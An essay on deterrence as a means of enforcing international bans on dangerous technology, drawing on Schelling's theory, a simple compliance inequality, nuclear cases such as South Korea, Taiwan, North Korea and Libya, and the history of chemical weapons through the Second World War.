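# Deterrence as a Means of Enforcing Bans on Dangerous Technology, and the Actors It Cannot Stop

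## How a threat can enforce a ban

Deterrence means persuading an actor not to do something by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Courts and armies rely on it, and governments use it to uphold international bans on dangerous technology. For example, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and bars every other member from acquiring them. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, forbids chemical weapons to all its members. Some people now propose a comparable ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

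Threats have little to do with why many governments comply with these bans. These governments never wanted the weapon, or they value their neighbours' promise to go without it too. A country's lack of a bomb is therefore weak evidence that a threat deterred it. Threats matter for governments, or smaller groups, that have the means to violate a ban and would gain by doing so.

### What a ban needs

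A threat can uphold a ban only if someone has defined the forbidden act, can detect it, can identify who did it, and will respond. The US National Academies, which include the spread of nuclear weapons among the things to deter, describe a similar sequence of anticipating the hostile act, detecting its beginnings, and then dissuading the would-be aggressor with a credible threat of punishment.

The banned act is hard to define. An enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and many ingredients of poison gas have ordinary industrial uses. An unclear definition also makes gradual cheating easier. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling describes an intruder who starts on a scale too small to provoke a reaction and then expands the intrusion by degrees, so that no single step triggers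 the threatened response. The usual remedy is to apply the threat to an earlier act that inspectors can observe, such as building an undeclared plant or refusing an inspection.

Specialised bodies detect violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). A violation is easy to attribute when the evidence is a large building on a state's own territory, but much harder to attribute when the evidence is a gas shell that landed in a civil war and each side blames the other.

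International bans differ most from domestic law in how they respond to violations. A burglar faces a police force that is stronger than he is and does not need his consent. States face no such force, because it would have to be stronger than the great powers, and none of them has agreed to create one. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions and authorise military action, but any of its five permanent members can veto either, and these are the same five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. The IAEA and the OPCW can inspect and report, but they have no troops and cannot impose embargoes. The response to a violation therefore depends on individual governments, each of which has its own trade to protect and fears retaliation.

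### Threats and physical prevention

Those governments can use force in two ways. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling distinguishes brute force, which takes what one wants, from coercion, which makes someone give it up. When a government enforces a ban, the equivalent of brute force is physical prevention, which stops an actor by removing its materials, facilities or freedom, whatever it believes or wants. Schelling observes that brute force works against weeds and floods as well as armies. Coercion needs a victim who has something to lose and who understands which behaviour will bring pain and which will avert it.

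He uses jail as an example of both. Authorities who use it to keep criminals off the streets measure success by how many they have behind bars, while those who use it to frighten people out of crime measure success by how few they have to put there. He also gives the example of a driver who threatens a collision to claim his place at a junction. The threat works if the other driver sees him, values his own car and has control of it, so it has no effect on an unmanned vehicle.

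Physical prevention is also limited, because brute force can accomplish only what requires no cooperation from the other side. Bombers can destroy a centrifuge hall, but they cannot make a government hand over its records or admit inspectors for the next twenty years. The government has to choose to do those things, so the enforcer still needs threats and offers. A single air raid can both destroy a plant and coerce, if it leaves the owner or another government watching in expectation of more raids.

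A threat can be used to keep an actor from starting something, which is deterrence, or to make it stop or undo something it is already doing, which Schelling called compellence. To deter, the threatener can lay a minefield and wait for the other side to make the first move. Compelling usually requires the threatener to act first and keep up the pressure until the other side yields. The threatener must also set a deadline, since otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance, and must say how much compliance is enough. Schelling notes that "Stop where you are" is simple, while "Go back" raises the question of how far.

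The threatener must also be able to bear the pressure until the target complies. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The mate laughs because all three men know that the captive can't tell them if his throat is cut.

Enforcing a technology ban shifts from deterrence to compellence when a programme begins. A government that has built nothing can comply by continuing to build nothing, without admitting that it was tempted. Once it has a plant running, it can comply only by shutting the plant, probably in public, and letting foreigners check. Enforcers who detect a programme late therefore lose time and must also rely on compellence, which is harder than deterrence.

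Deterrence can work through punishment or denial. Deterrence by punishment relies on a threat to penalise a violator afterwards, while deterrence by denial discourages a violation by making it look likely to fail. The distinction owes much to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who set out in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) to join deterrence and defence, which writers on strategy had kept apart. He argued that a defence strong enough to defeat an attack may also discourage anyone from trying one. Export controls can have this effect on a weapons programme, and so can a known ability to destroy a plant before it is finished. Denial works through the target's expectations, so a government that drops a project because it expects bombers to wreck it has been deterred by denial, whereas bombing a plant that it builds anyway is physical prevention.

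### Credibility and assurance

A threat works only if the target believes that the threatener will carry it out (credibility) and that others will leave the target alone if it complies (assurance).

A country's threat to defend its own territory is easy to believe. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, Schelling writes, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. A threat to attack a distant country for breaking a treaty is also hard to believe, because the target can see that the attack would be a burden to the attacker and that the attacker would not be fighting for survival. Schelling's main remedy is to give up the means of backing out, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it so that the enemy must expect a fight. He thinks that when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone saw an option that the American government had failed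 to close off. Collective enforcement of a treaty leaves many such options open, since each government can hope that another will do the hard part.

A reputation for recklessness can also make a threat believable. Schelling gives the example of a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who carries explosive in his jacket. The London police leave him alone only because they believe he would set it off. Schelling doubts that a government which has to appear responsible can keep up an appearance of recklessness for long.

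Assurance gets less attention, but a threat doesn't work without it. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it also implies "And if you stop I won't". Schelling admits that he sometimes controlled his children with vague warnings of his anger, until one child pointed out to another that "Daddy's mad already." If he was already angry, behaving well would not prevent it. Between states, a threat without assurance can backfire, because an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has a stronger reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner.

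Under deterrence, each day that the target abstains and is not attacked gives it more reason to trust the promise that it will be left alone if it complies. Under compellence, a government told to dismantle its programme has no such record to rely on. It has to guess whether a second demand will follow, and by then it will have given up its bargaining leverage.

### The compliance condition

One inequality holds these pieces together. Let B be what the actor expects to gain by violating the ban and C the penalty. Let p be the chance that it suffers the penalty after violating, and q the chance that it suffers the same harm anyway while complying. Violating is then worth B − pC to the actor, and complying is worth −qC. The actor complies if complying is worth more, which rearranges to:

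(p − q) × C > B

A more credible threat raises p, the probability that the actor is punished if it breaks the ban. Stronger assurance lowers q, the probability that it is punished even if it complies. The strength of the deterrent is the difference between p and q, multiplied by the size of the penalty.

Suppose that B is 100 and C is 200, in whatever units the actor uses. The actor thinks inspectors have a 0.8 chance of catching it, and that other governments have a 0.75 chance of acting on what the inspectors find, so p is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If it feels safe as long as it complies, q is zero. Then (p − q)C is 0.6 × 200 = 120, which is more than 100, so the actor complies. Now suppose the enforcers talk of overthrowing the government whether or not it complies, and q rises to 0.2. Then (p − q)C falls to 0.4 × 200 = 80, which is less than 100, so the actor violates the ban even though the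 penalty is as heavy as before and just as likely to follow a violation.

Enforcers in that position might try a heavier penalty, but with q at 0.2 it would have to exceed 250 to restore compliance. If q rose to 0.6, no penalty would work, because the actor would think punishment equally likely whether or not it complied. A heavier penalty can even make violation more attractive if the actor puts p below q, as it may when the forbidden weapon would protect its owner from attack.

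Denial and rewards can also restore compliance. If denial lowers the actor's estimate of its project's chance of success to 0.7, the expected gain drops from 100 to 70, and the weakened threat of 80 is enough again. An offer of trade worth 30 to a complying government would also work, provided the government believes the offer will last, because it would then expect to lose 110 by breaking the ban.

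Every term in the inequality is the target's own estimate. p is low if the target thinks the enforcer is bluffing, even when the enforcer is resolved to act, and q is high if the target expects an invasion that nobody has planned. B and C likewise depend on what the target wants and fears. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, therefore calls for "tailoring" deterrence to the particular opponent, whose decisions may depend on religion, ideology or perceptions of risk that the deterring side does not share.

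The inequality simplifies a great deal by treating a government as a single mind making a single choice, and nobody can measure the terms in advance. It can also be made to fit any outcome afterwards, since an observer can always suppose that B was large enough. It is most useful for predicting whether compliance should rise or fall when conditions change, such as when inspections improve or when the enforcers start to threaten a government that has complied.

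### Certainty and severity

When q is zero, the inequality gives p and C equal weight, so doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the punishment. Research on crime suggests that people do not respond equally to the two. Daniel Nagin, an American criminologist, found that making punishments more severe does little to deter individual offenders, while the perceived chance of getting caught matters far more. He still thinks the criminal justice system as a whole deters a great deal of crime, and that the open question is how much more any further measure would deter.

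This finding applies only partly to states. A government that expects to keep its programme secret has little reason to dwell on the penalty, so detection should matter at least as much as it does for burglars. But a heavier penalty usually also does more harm to the governments that impose it, a problem courts mostly avoid. The target is then less likely to believe that those governments will go through with it, so raising C can lower p.

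Criminologists study large numbers of offenders, many of whom act on impulse, and they often compare sentences that differ by a few years. Officials plan weapons programmes over years, with time to think about consequences, and the possible penalties range from a reprimand to the destruction of the regime. Such programmes are also far too few to yield comparable statistics. The criminologists' findings give enforcers a good reason to spend money on detection, but leave open how much a very heavy penalty adds when the target is a state.

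### From diplomacy to force

When governments discover a violation, they usually try diplomacy first, then sanctions, and then force, which they claim is self-defence. Diplomacy includes demands for access, private warnings and offers of aid in return for restraint. Sanctions cut the violator off from arms, technology, credit or export markets. The Security Council can order them, or governments can impose them on their own authority. Force may be preventive, against a danger that may arise later, or pre-emptive, against an attack that the attacking government believes is imminent. The legal case for a strike depends heavily on which it is.

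Governments have several reasons to try the milder steps first. The evidence may be wrong, and they can withdraw a diplomatic protest but cannot undo an air raid. Mild measures also burden the enforcers less, so they are easier to sustain and more credible as threats. Starting with them lets governments keep threatening the harshest ones. Schelling stresses that it is the expectation of more violence that changes behaviour, and a government that has already suffered everything its enemies can do has no further harm to avoid by complying.

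Slow pressure can also make force unnecessary. Schelling remarks that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force when they can turn off the water and wait. His historical example is from June 1945, when French troops had occupied a province in northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and it left without anyone having to fire on an ally. But the French army depended absolutely on those supplies, and the French themselves called what they wanted a "minor frontier adjustment". A government seeking a weapon that it thinks will secure its survival wants that weapon much more than the French wanted the territory, and it usually has other suppliers.

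Patience gives the violator time to finish its project, since sanctions may take years to work. Each deadline that passes without consequence also leads it to lower its estimate of p. By the time the enforcers reach the last step, the programme may be nearly complete and the violator may no longer believe them.

### Actors who ignore costs

Threats work by changing the consequences an actor expects, so they cannot deter an actor who ignores consequences.

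Deterrence works only on actors who change their conduct when the losses they expect change. People often call such actors rational, but "cost-responsive" is a plainer name, because they need not have good aims or sound beliefs. A ruler who would gladly gas a rebellious town may hold back because he expects to lose his throne over it, and a man with absurd ideas about his enemies can still be afraid of them. The loss they fear need not be personal. Someone indifferent to his own death may care a good deal about whether his movement outlives him, which is why Schelling says that a coercer must learn what an adversary treasures as well as what scares him.

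A violation therefore does not show that the violator is irrational in this sense. In the worked example, the actor that went ahead, with an expected cost of 80 against a gain of 100, weighed costs in the same way as the actor that complied when the expected cost was 120. To tell a government that ignores costs from one that has accepted them, an observer would need to see whether its behavior changes when the expected costs change.

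Outsiders often lack such a view, and an example from Schelling shows how easily they can go wrong. He writes that Western threats "did not get through" very well to Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister then in dispute with Britain over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in the early 1950s, and compares this to threatening a puppy that cannot understand. His evidence is that Mossadegh wore pyjamas, reportedly wept, and left British and American diplomats unsure whether he had understood their warnings. But Mossadegh might have left them just as unsure if he had understood the warnings and thought the oil was worth the risk.

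## Nuclear weapons: South Korea, Taiwan and North Korea

Several governments have started nuclear weapons programmes and then learned that continuing would harm them more than they had thought. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure. North Korea froze part of its programme for eight years and then built a bomb anyway. All three belonged to the NPT, but most of the pressure on them came from outside the treaty.

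### The treaty and the threats behind it

Under the NPT, members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, the five recognised nuclear states, which had all tested a device before 1967, promise to share civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. About 190 states belong to the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never admitted it.

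The treaty lists no penalties for breaking this bargain, and it allows members to withdraw lawfully. Under Article X, which Nielsen and Simpson (2004) reproduce, a member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member alone makes that judgement, but must explain its reasons to the Security Council. A government can therefore accept civilian help for years, learn what it needs, and then leave.

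Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board must call on the offending state to correct the violation and must report the non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does nothing, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of equipment, and the agency's members can suspend the state's privileges. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat observe in *IAEA safeguards sanctions* that these nuclear penalties are practically the only formal ones. Losing nuclear assistance would hurt a country that relies on imported reactors but have little effect on one that has built its own.

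The Board can find a state in non-compliance without proof of a bomb. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, points out that inspectors would be unlikely to find one, so the standard agreement lets the Board act when the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons. A state therefore cannot escape a finding by locking the inspectors out. Carlson also notes that the IAEA's members have never settled on definitions of "diversion" or "non-compliance", which leaves the Board wide discretion. By 2022 it had made six findings, against Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011). Romania's new government had itself disclosed what the old one did, and the Board reported that case to the Security Council for information only. The Board can also be slow. It found against Iran again in June 2025 but did not refer that breach to the Security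 Council until September 2026 (The Express Tribune, 2026). Any permanent member can then veto action against a friendly state.

National laws and alliances supply much of the threat that this procedure lacks. In 1976 and 1977 the US Congress passed two amendments that cut off American economic and military aid to countries importing enrichment or reprocessing technology outside strict conditions. (Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, from used reactor fuel.) Such a law makes the threat more believable because a president no longer has to take the initiative in punishing a friendly country, although Congress allowed him to waive the penalty. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme and restored it two years later, when it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

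Countries that relied on American protection had far more than aid to lose.

### South Korea

In 1970 the Nixon administration told South Korea that it would begin withdrawing American troops. APLN's *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (2020), a brief from a network of Asia-Pacific policy specialists, traces the country's nuclear weapons programme to that decision, which left President Park Chung Hee looking for another way to deter North Korea. *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* argues instead that Park wanted the weapons mostly for political and symbolic reasons.

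It is also unclear what Park ordered. According to a secret report to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, published by the National Security Archive (2017), he reportedly told his scientists to build bombs by 1977. A 1978 CIA report describes a less specific decision, made in late 1974, to develop the technology for a long-term nuclear option.

American officials could see what South Korea was trying to buy, so they did not have to settle the question. It was negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant and with Canada for reactors. India had tested a nuclear device in May 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, so any country that wanted both kinds of equipment now attracted attention. Park added to the alarm in June 1975 when he told the *Washington Post*, in an interview quoted in *Falling-out of nuclear suppliers*, that South Korea would have to develop its own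 nuclear capability if it lost the American nuclear umbrella.

The Ford administration warned Seoul that the French plant would put American loans for a nuclear power station at risk, and later that it could damage the whole security relationship. It also lobbied the sellers. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, which summarises the declassified documents, describes strong American pressure combined with Canadian and French help. Park broke off the talks with France in January 1976 and, according to the CIA, suspended the whole weapons programme that December.

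If the United States had carried out its threat to abandon South Korea, Park would have had more reason to build a bomb. He could presumably see this but gave way anyway, most likely because he would have lost American protection immediately, years before he had a usable arsenal, and North Korea could have attacked in between. The United States could also offer a believable assurance of protection, since it had kept troops in South Korea since the Korean War and still had some 40,000 there. President Carter weakened that assurance in 1977 by announcing that he would withdraw the ground troops, but he shelved the plan in 1979.

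South Korea could also comply cheaply. It had not built a reprocessing plant, so Park only had to cancel an order.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's leaders had at least as much reason to want a bomb. China, which claims the island, tested one in 1964 and took over Taiwan's seat at the United Nations in 1971. Taiwan bought a Canadian research reactor similar to India's and looked abroad for a reprocessing plant. American diplomats objected early. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) cites a November 1973 embassy cable reporting that the foreign minister had again promised that Taiwan would not acquire such a plant.

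After receiving reports in 1976 that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing fuel, the United States threatened to end civilian nuclear cooperation. The premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised that Taiwan would stop. American experts visited, and in 1977 the Carter administration insisted on tighter limits. Taiwanese scientists nevertheless went back to weapons-related work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States. The Reagan administration then demanded that Taiwan permanently close the research reactor, and Taiwan did so.

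Taiwan was even less able to refuse than South Korea. The United States had stopped recognising its government in 1979 but went on selling it weapons, and no other major power was likely to take over as its supplier. American-designed reactors also produced a large share of its electricity.

In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller uses Taiwan to argue that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a programme already under way, provided that the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Taiwan's return to weapons work complicates this a little, because it suggests that the government underestimated that risk twice. It gave in to pressure in the 1970s but remained interested in the weapon. It tried again once it thought it could escape notice, and the United States found out only through an informer.

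The United States later asked Taiwan for a broader commitment. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* refers to a civilian nuclear agreement, negotiated under President Obama, that required Taiwan to promise not to make any nuclear fuel. Inspectors can check such a promise fairly easily.

### Sanctions and the selection effect

South Korea and Taiwan left a record because they had started nuclear weapons programmes. If a threat deters a government before it starts one, historians have no programme to find.

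Miller tried to measure this hidden effect in a 2014 study. He compiled a new data set of US sanctions over nuclear proliferation, statistically analyzed countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, and added case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He reasoned that if the threat of sanctions deters, countries that depended on the United States economically and for their security should have become less likely to seek a bomb once the threat was credible, which he dates to the late 1970s.

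*Nicholas Miller*, a 2014 profile from Brown University, reports that nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and that only a couple had done so since. Miller set out to explain this decline, and in his thesis he attributes most of it to the deterrent effect of sanctions. He found that the threat of sanctions had deterred governments from starting programmes, while sanctions had failed to halt programmes already under way.

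A selection effect explains both the poor record of sanctions and the success of threatening them. Governments that considered a bomb but feared sanctions dropped the idea before facing any, so the governments that end up under sanctions are those the threat did not deter.

Suppose that ten governments each value a bomb at 100 and put the chance of sanctions at 0.5. Six of them would lose 300 under sanctions, because they trade with the United States and rely on its troops. The other four would lose only 80. The six expect to lose 150, which is more than the bomb is worth to them, so they never start. The four expect to lose 40 and go ahead. Even if the United States then sanctions all four, none of them gives in, because the bomb is worth more to them than the 80 they lose. The policy has prevented six of the ten programmes, but anyone who counts only the sanctions that were imposed will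 conclude that it failed every time.

With the same figures, a dependent government might start a weapons program and then stop. If it put the chance of sanctions at 0.2, it would expect to lose 60 and would start. If American officials then persuaded it that the chance was 0.9, its expected loss would rise to 270 and it would stop.

Miller's measure of dependence creates the main difficulty with his argument, because the countries that depend on the United States for security are usually the ones it protects, and a protected country has less need of a bomb. Miller thinks these countries are also more sensitive to norms that the United States promotes. The timing partly answers this objection, because the United States was protecting its allies long before the late 1970s, while the restraint he reports among dependent states dates from the sanctions laws. But many more countries joined the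 NPT in the same years. Exporters of nuclear technology also agreed on common controls after India's test, which made a bomb harder to build whether or not a government feared sanctions. Bell (2023) treats sanctions as one of many American methods, alongside cooperation with the Soviet Union and leverage over other countries' civilian nuclear programmes.

Miller's results also come from a period when Congress took an active part in nonproliferation. A reviewer of his work for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, asks whether that involvement can survive partisan polarisation. The reviewer cites President Trump's rejection of his predecessor's nuclear deal with Iran. A government has less reason to accept a deal if it expects the next president to abandon it.

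### Fear and other reasons to comply

Most members of the NPT have never tried to build a bomb, and fear of sanctions is unlikely to explain every case. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, because they negotiate terms that suit them and their officials then build routines around those terms. On this "managerial" view, most violations come from unclear rules or from governments that lack the means to comply, so clarification and technical help do more good than punishment.

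The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that a high rate of compliance proves little. Most treaties, they argued, require roughly what governments would have done anyway. A treaty that requires sacrifice gives its members a reason to cheat, and the bigger the sacrifice, the more enforcement the treaty needs.

Each side is probably right about different members of the NPT. New Zealand gives up very little by promising not to build nuclear weapons, so nobody needs to threaten it. South Korea under Park was giving up weapons that he wanted.

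This mixture of members makes the treaty's effect hard to measure. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports on 13 quantitative studies. Six found less proliferation among NPT members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. A country with no interest in a bomb gives up nothing by joining, but it then looks like a success for the treaty in the data.

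Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They used data about each country to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with similar non-members. They estimated the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members, nearly six times as high. Their correction can only account for motives that show up in the data, and a government that secretly wants a bomb will try to hide its motives. As CSIS explains, though, the missing factors would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

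Even if the treaty has an effect of that size, fear could still be part of the reason. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* describes two explanations from optimists. One is that the treaty helps members learn what others are doing, which makes cheating riskier. The other is domestic politics. The first is partly an argument about deterrence, since inspections make a secret programme easier to discover and therefore to punish.

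South Korea's record is more informative on this point than the statistics. Seoul ratified the NPT in April 1975, but Park kept negotiating for the French plant until the following January. The treaty alone had not stopped him, and he was plainly still interested. American pressure stopped him, but only because he had an alliance he wanted to keep. The threat was to withdraw the security guarantee, so for a country in that position it makes little sense to ask whether the guarantee or the threat was effective.

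### North Korea

North Korea had no American alliance to lose, and it was already under American sanctions. It joined the NPT in 1985. When inspectors began work in 1992, they found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and the IAEA asked to inspect two suspect sites. On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) lists its reasons as the demand for those inspections and Team Spirit, an American and South Korean military exercise that North Korea called a rehearsal for nuclear war. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before the notice would have taken effect.

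In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site. But Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery, and American commanders expected a strike to start a war with enormous casualties. China might have joined in, since it had fought for North Korea in the Korean War and had a defence treaty with it. North Korea's leaders therefore had good reason to doubt that the United States would attack, however much damage an attack would do them.

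The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme under inspection. The United States promised fuel oil, two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons, and steps towards normal relations. The freeze lasted eight years, but neither side fully kept its word. The reactors fell far behind schedule and the United States was slow to lift sanctions, while North Korea secretly worked on uranium enrichment. American intelligence agencies had identified the enrichment effort by 2000, according to The Cipher Brief's *Pyongyang’s Bet*. The agreement collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about it in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the NPT in January 2003, claiming that it had only one day left to serve of its earlier withdrawal notice.

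North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within days, with China and Russia voting in favor, and tightened them after later tests. By the end of 2017 the Council had banned most of the country's main exports, including coal, and capped its oil imports. Nikitin and Gettinger, in *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons And Missile Programs*, count six nuclear tests in all.

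Enforcement has weakened since then. The UN panel of experts that monitored the sanctions disbanded in April 2024, after Russia vetoed its renewal. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, formed their own monitoring team, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korea, U.S., allies reaffirm North Korea denuclearization goal*. The team can publish its findings but cannot make China or Russia act on them. In the spring of 2026, a researcher showed the Security Council satellite images of ships apparently loading banned cargo in North Korea. The United States then asked for stricter enforcement, while China and Russia favoured looser restrictions, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Στο Συμβούλιο Ασφαλείας του ΟΗΕ τα πυρηνικά της Β. Κορέας* (2026). That October, the United States, Australia and the European Union added their own sanctions. A spokesman for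 North Korea's foreign ministry replied that sanctions might work on the weak but never on his country, according to Enikos' *Βόρεια Κορέα* (2026).

North Korea gained a second protector in June 2024, when it signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia. It has sent Russia soldiers, shells and missiles for the war in Ukraine. According to *The Strategic Failure on North Korea’s Nuclear Rise*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, Russia probably provides food, energy and technical help in return.

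Estimates of North Korea's arsenal differ by a factor of two or three. The Cipher Brief's *That Other Nuclear Nightmare* cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of 50 warheads, with material for up to 40 more. A South Korean defence institute has published an estimate of 127 to 150. The IAEA has had no access to the country since 2009, so nobody outside can check these figures. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board on 18 November 2026 that North Korea had been building another extension to its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon. *UN Nuclear Watchdog Voices “Serious Concern” As North Korea Expands Uranium Enrichment* (Birchall, 2026) reports that the exterior was complete by late October. A week after Grossi spoke, Kim Jong Un toured nuclear facilities and called for a stronger arsenal. Libnanews' *Nordkorea* (2026) found no sign of planned talks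 with Washington.

### The example of Libya

North Korean officials often cite Libya when they explain why they will not disarm. In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, announced after secret talks with the United States and Britain that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Scholars disagree about whether he acted mainly to end Libya's economic isolation or because the invasion of Iraq had frightened him. Libya handed over its centrifuge equipment, much of it never assembled, and in 2006 the United States restored full diplomatic relations. In 2011, when Gaddafi's forces were fighting an uprising, NATO aircraft attacked them under a Security Council mandate to protect civilians. His government fell, and rebels killed him.

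During the bombing of Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the Americans had disarmed the country with promises of security and better relations and then attacked it. North Korean state media cited Libya again after the nuclear test of January 2016, and added Saddam Hussein's Iraq as another example.

This account serves North Korea's interests, and Libya cannot be why it built the bomb, since it tested devices in 2006 and 2009, before NATO attacked Libya in 2011. Gaddafi also might not have had a working weapon by then, even if he had kept his programme. But the argument is harder to dismiss as a reason for keeping an existing arsenal. NATO attacked Libya over a different dispute, even though Libya had complied with the weapons ban. The q in the compliance condition covers this kind of harm too, because losing power is just as bad for a ruler whatever the reason for the attack.

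The assurances and sanctions relief in a disarmament deal usually relate only to the weapons. Miller (2019) suggests that governments should make this relief prompt and meaningful, and that they may sometimes have to lift sanctions imposed over other disputes too. It would be much harder for them to promise never to take sides in a future civil war.

### North Korea's calculation

North Korea's leaders seem to weigh the consequences of their actions. They suspended their withdrawal from the NPT while talks with the United States offered them something, and they froze their plutonium programme for eight years in exchange for fuel and promises. When they cheated, they used enrichment, which is easier to hide than a reactor. As Nikitin and Gettinger report, American intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that Kim views the weapons as a "guarantor of regime security" and has no intention of renouncing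 them. A leader with that belief can weigh the consequences carefully and still refuse to disarm.

Invented figures can illustrate how the compliance condition applies to North Korea. Suppose that its leaders valued the prestige and bargaining power of a bomb at 50, and put the harm from full international sanctions at 100. They thought the chance of those sanctions was 0.9 if they built a bomb and 0.2 even if they complied, since they did not trust their enemies to leave them alone. Building a bomb would then raise their expected harm from sanctions by (0.9 − 0.2) × 100 = 70, which is more than the 50 they would gain, so the threat would deter them.

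The risk of invasion makes the bomb more valuable to them. They value staying in power at 1,000, and they think the chance of losing it to an invasion is 0.05 without a bomb and 0.02 with one. The protection is therefore worth another (0.05 − 0.02) × 1,000 = 30. The total gain is 80, which is more than 70, so they build the bomb. Threatening a more destructive invasion would only make the bomb more valuable to them. A promise that lowered their estimate of the risk without a bomb from 0.05 to 0.02 would have restored compliance without further sanctions.

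That promise would be much harder to make now that North Korea has nuclear weapons and trade with China and Russia has reduced the effect of sanctions. In 1994 the United States asked it to stop a programme in return for fuel and reactors. Today its leaders would have to hand over an arsenal that they believe keeps them alive, and trust that no later American president would take advantage of their disarmament.

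## Chemical weapons: from the First World War to Syria

The ban on poison gas is older than the NPT, and for most of its history it relied on a different threat, mainly that an enemy would retaliate with gas. Until 1997 there was no permanent inspectorate for chemical weapons, and the main treaty let governments keep as many as they liked.

### The Geneva Protocol

On 22 April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium, in the first large gas attack of the First World War. Germany had accepted a declaration at The Hague in 1899 against projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, but it could argue that a cylinder was not a projectile. Britain retaliated with chlorine that September. By the end of the war gas had killed about 90,000 men, according to The Century Foundation, an American think tank.

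The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It did not ban making or storing them, and it set up no inspections or penalties. Many governments, including those of Britain, France and the Soviet Union, joined with reservations stating that the Protocol bound them only towards other parties, and would stop binding them towards an enemy that used gas first. In effect, they promised only not to use gas first, and each kept a stock of it to retaliate against anyone who did.

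That arrangement did not protect countries without gas. Italy had joined the Protocol, but it used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and the Ethiopians had no gas to retaliate with. The League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy over the invasion but excluded oil, and it lifted them in July 1936 after Italy had won. Japan, which had signed the Protocol without ratifying it, used gas in China from 1937.

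### Why the armies in Europe did not use gas

Many people expected gas to be used in the next European war, and the British government issued masks to almost the whole population. German chemists discovered the nerve agents tabun in 1936 and sarin in 1938. Both were far deadlier than mustard gas and unknown to Germany's enemies, and German factories went on to make thousands of tons of tabun. Yet neither side used gas in battle in Europe on any large scale.

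The obvious explanation is that each side feared the other would retaliate. In May 1942 Churchill announced that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would drop it on Germany. When Hitler asked about nerve agents in 1943, an executive of the chemical company IG Farben reportedly told him that the Allies could probably make them too, which was wrong. If the story is true, this mistake helped to deter him. Moral scruples are not a plausible explanation for Hitler's restraint, since his government was using gas chambers to murder millions of people who could not retaliate.

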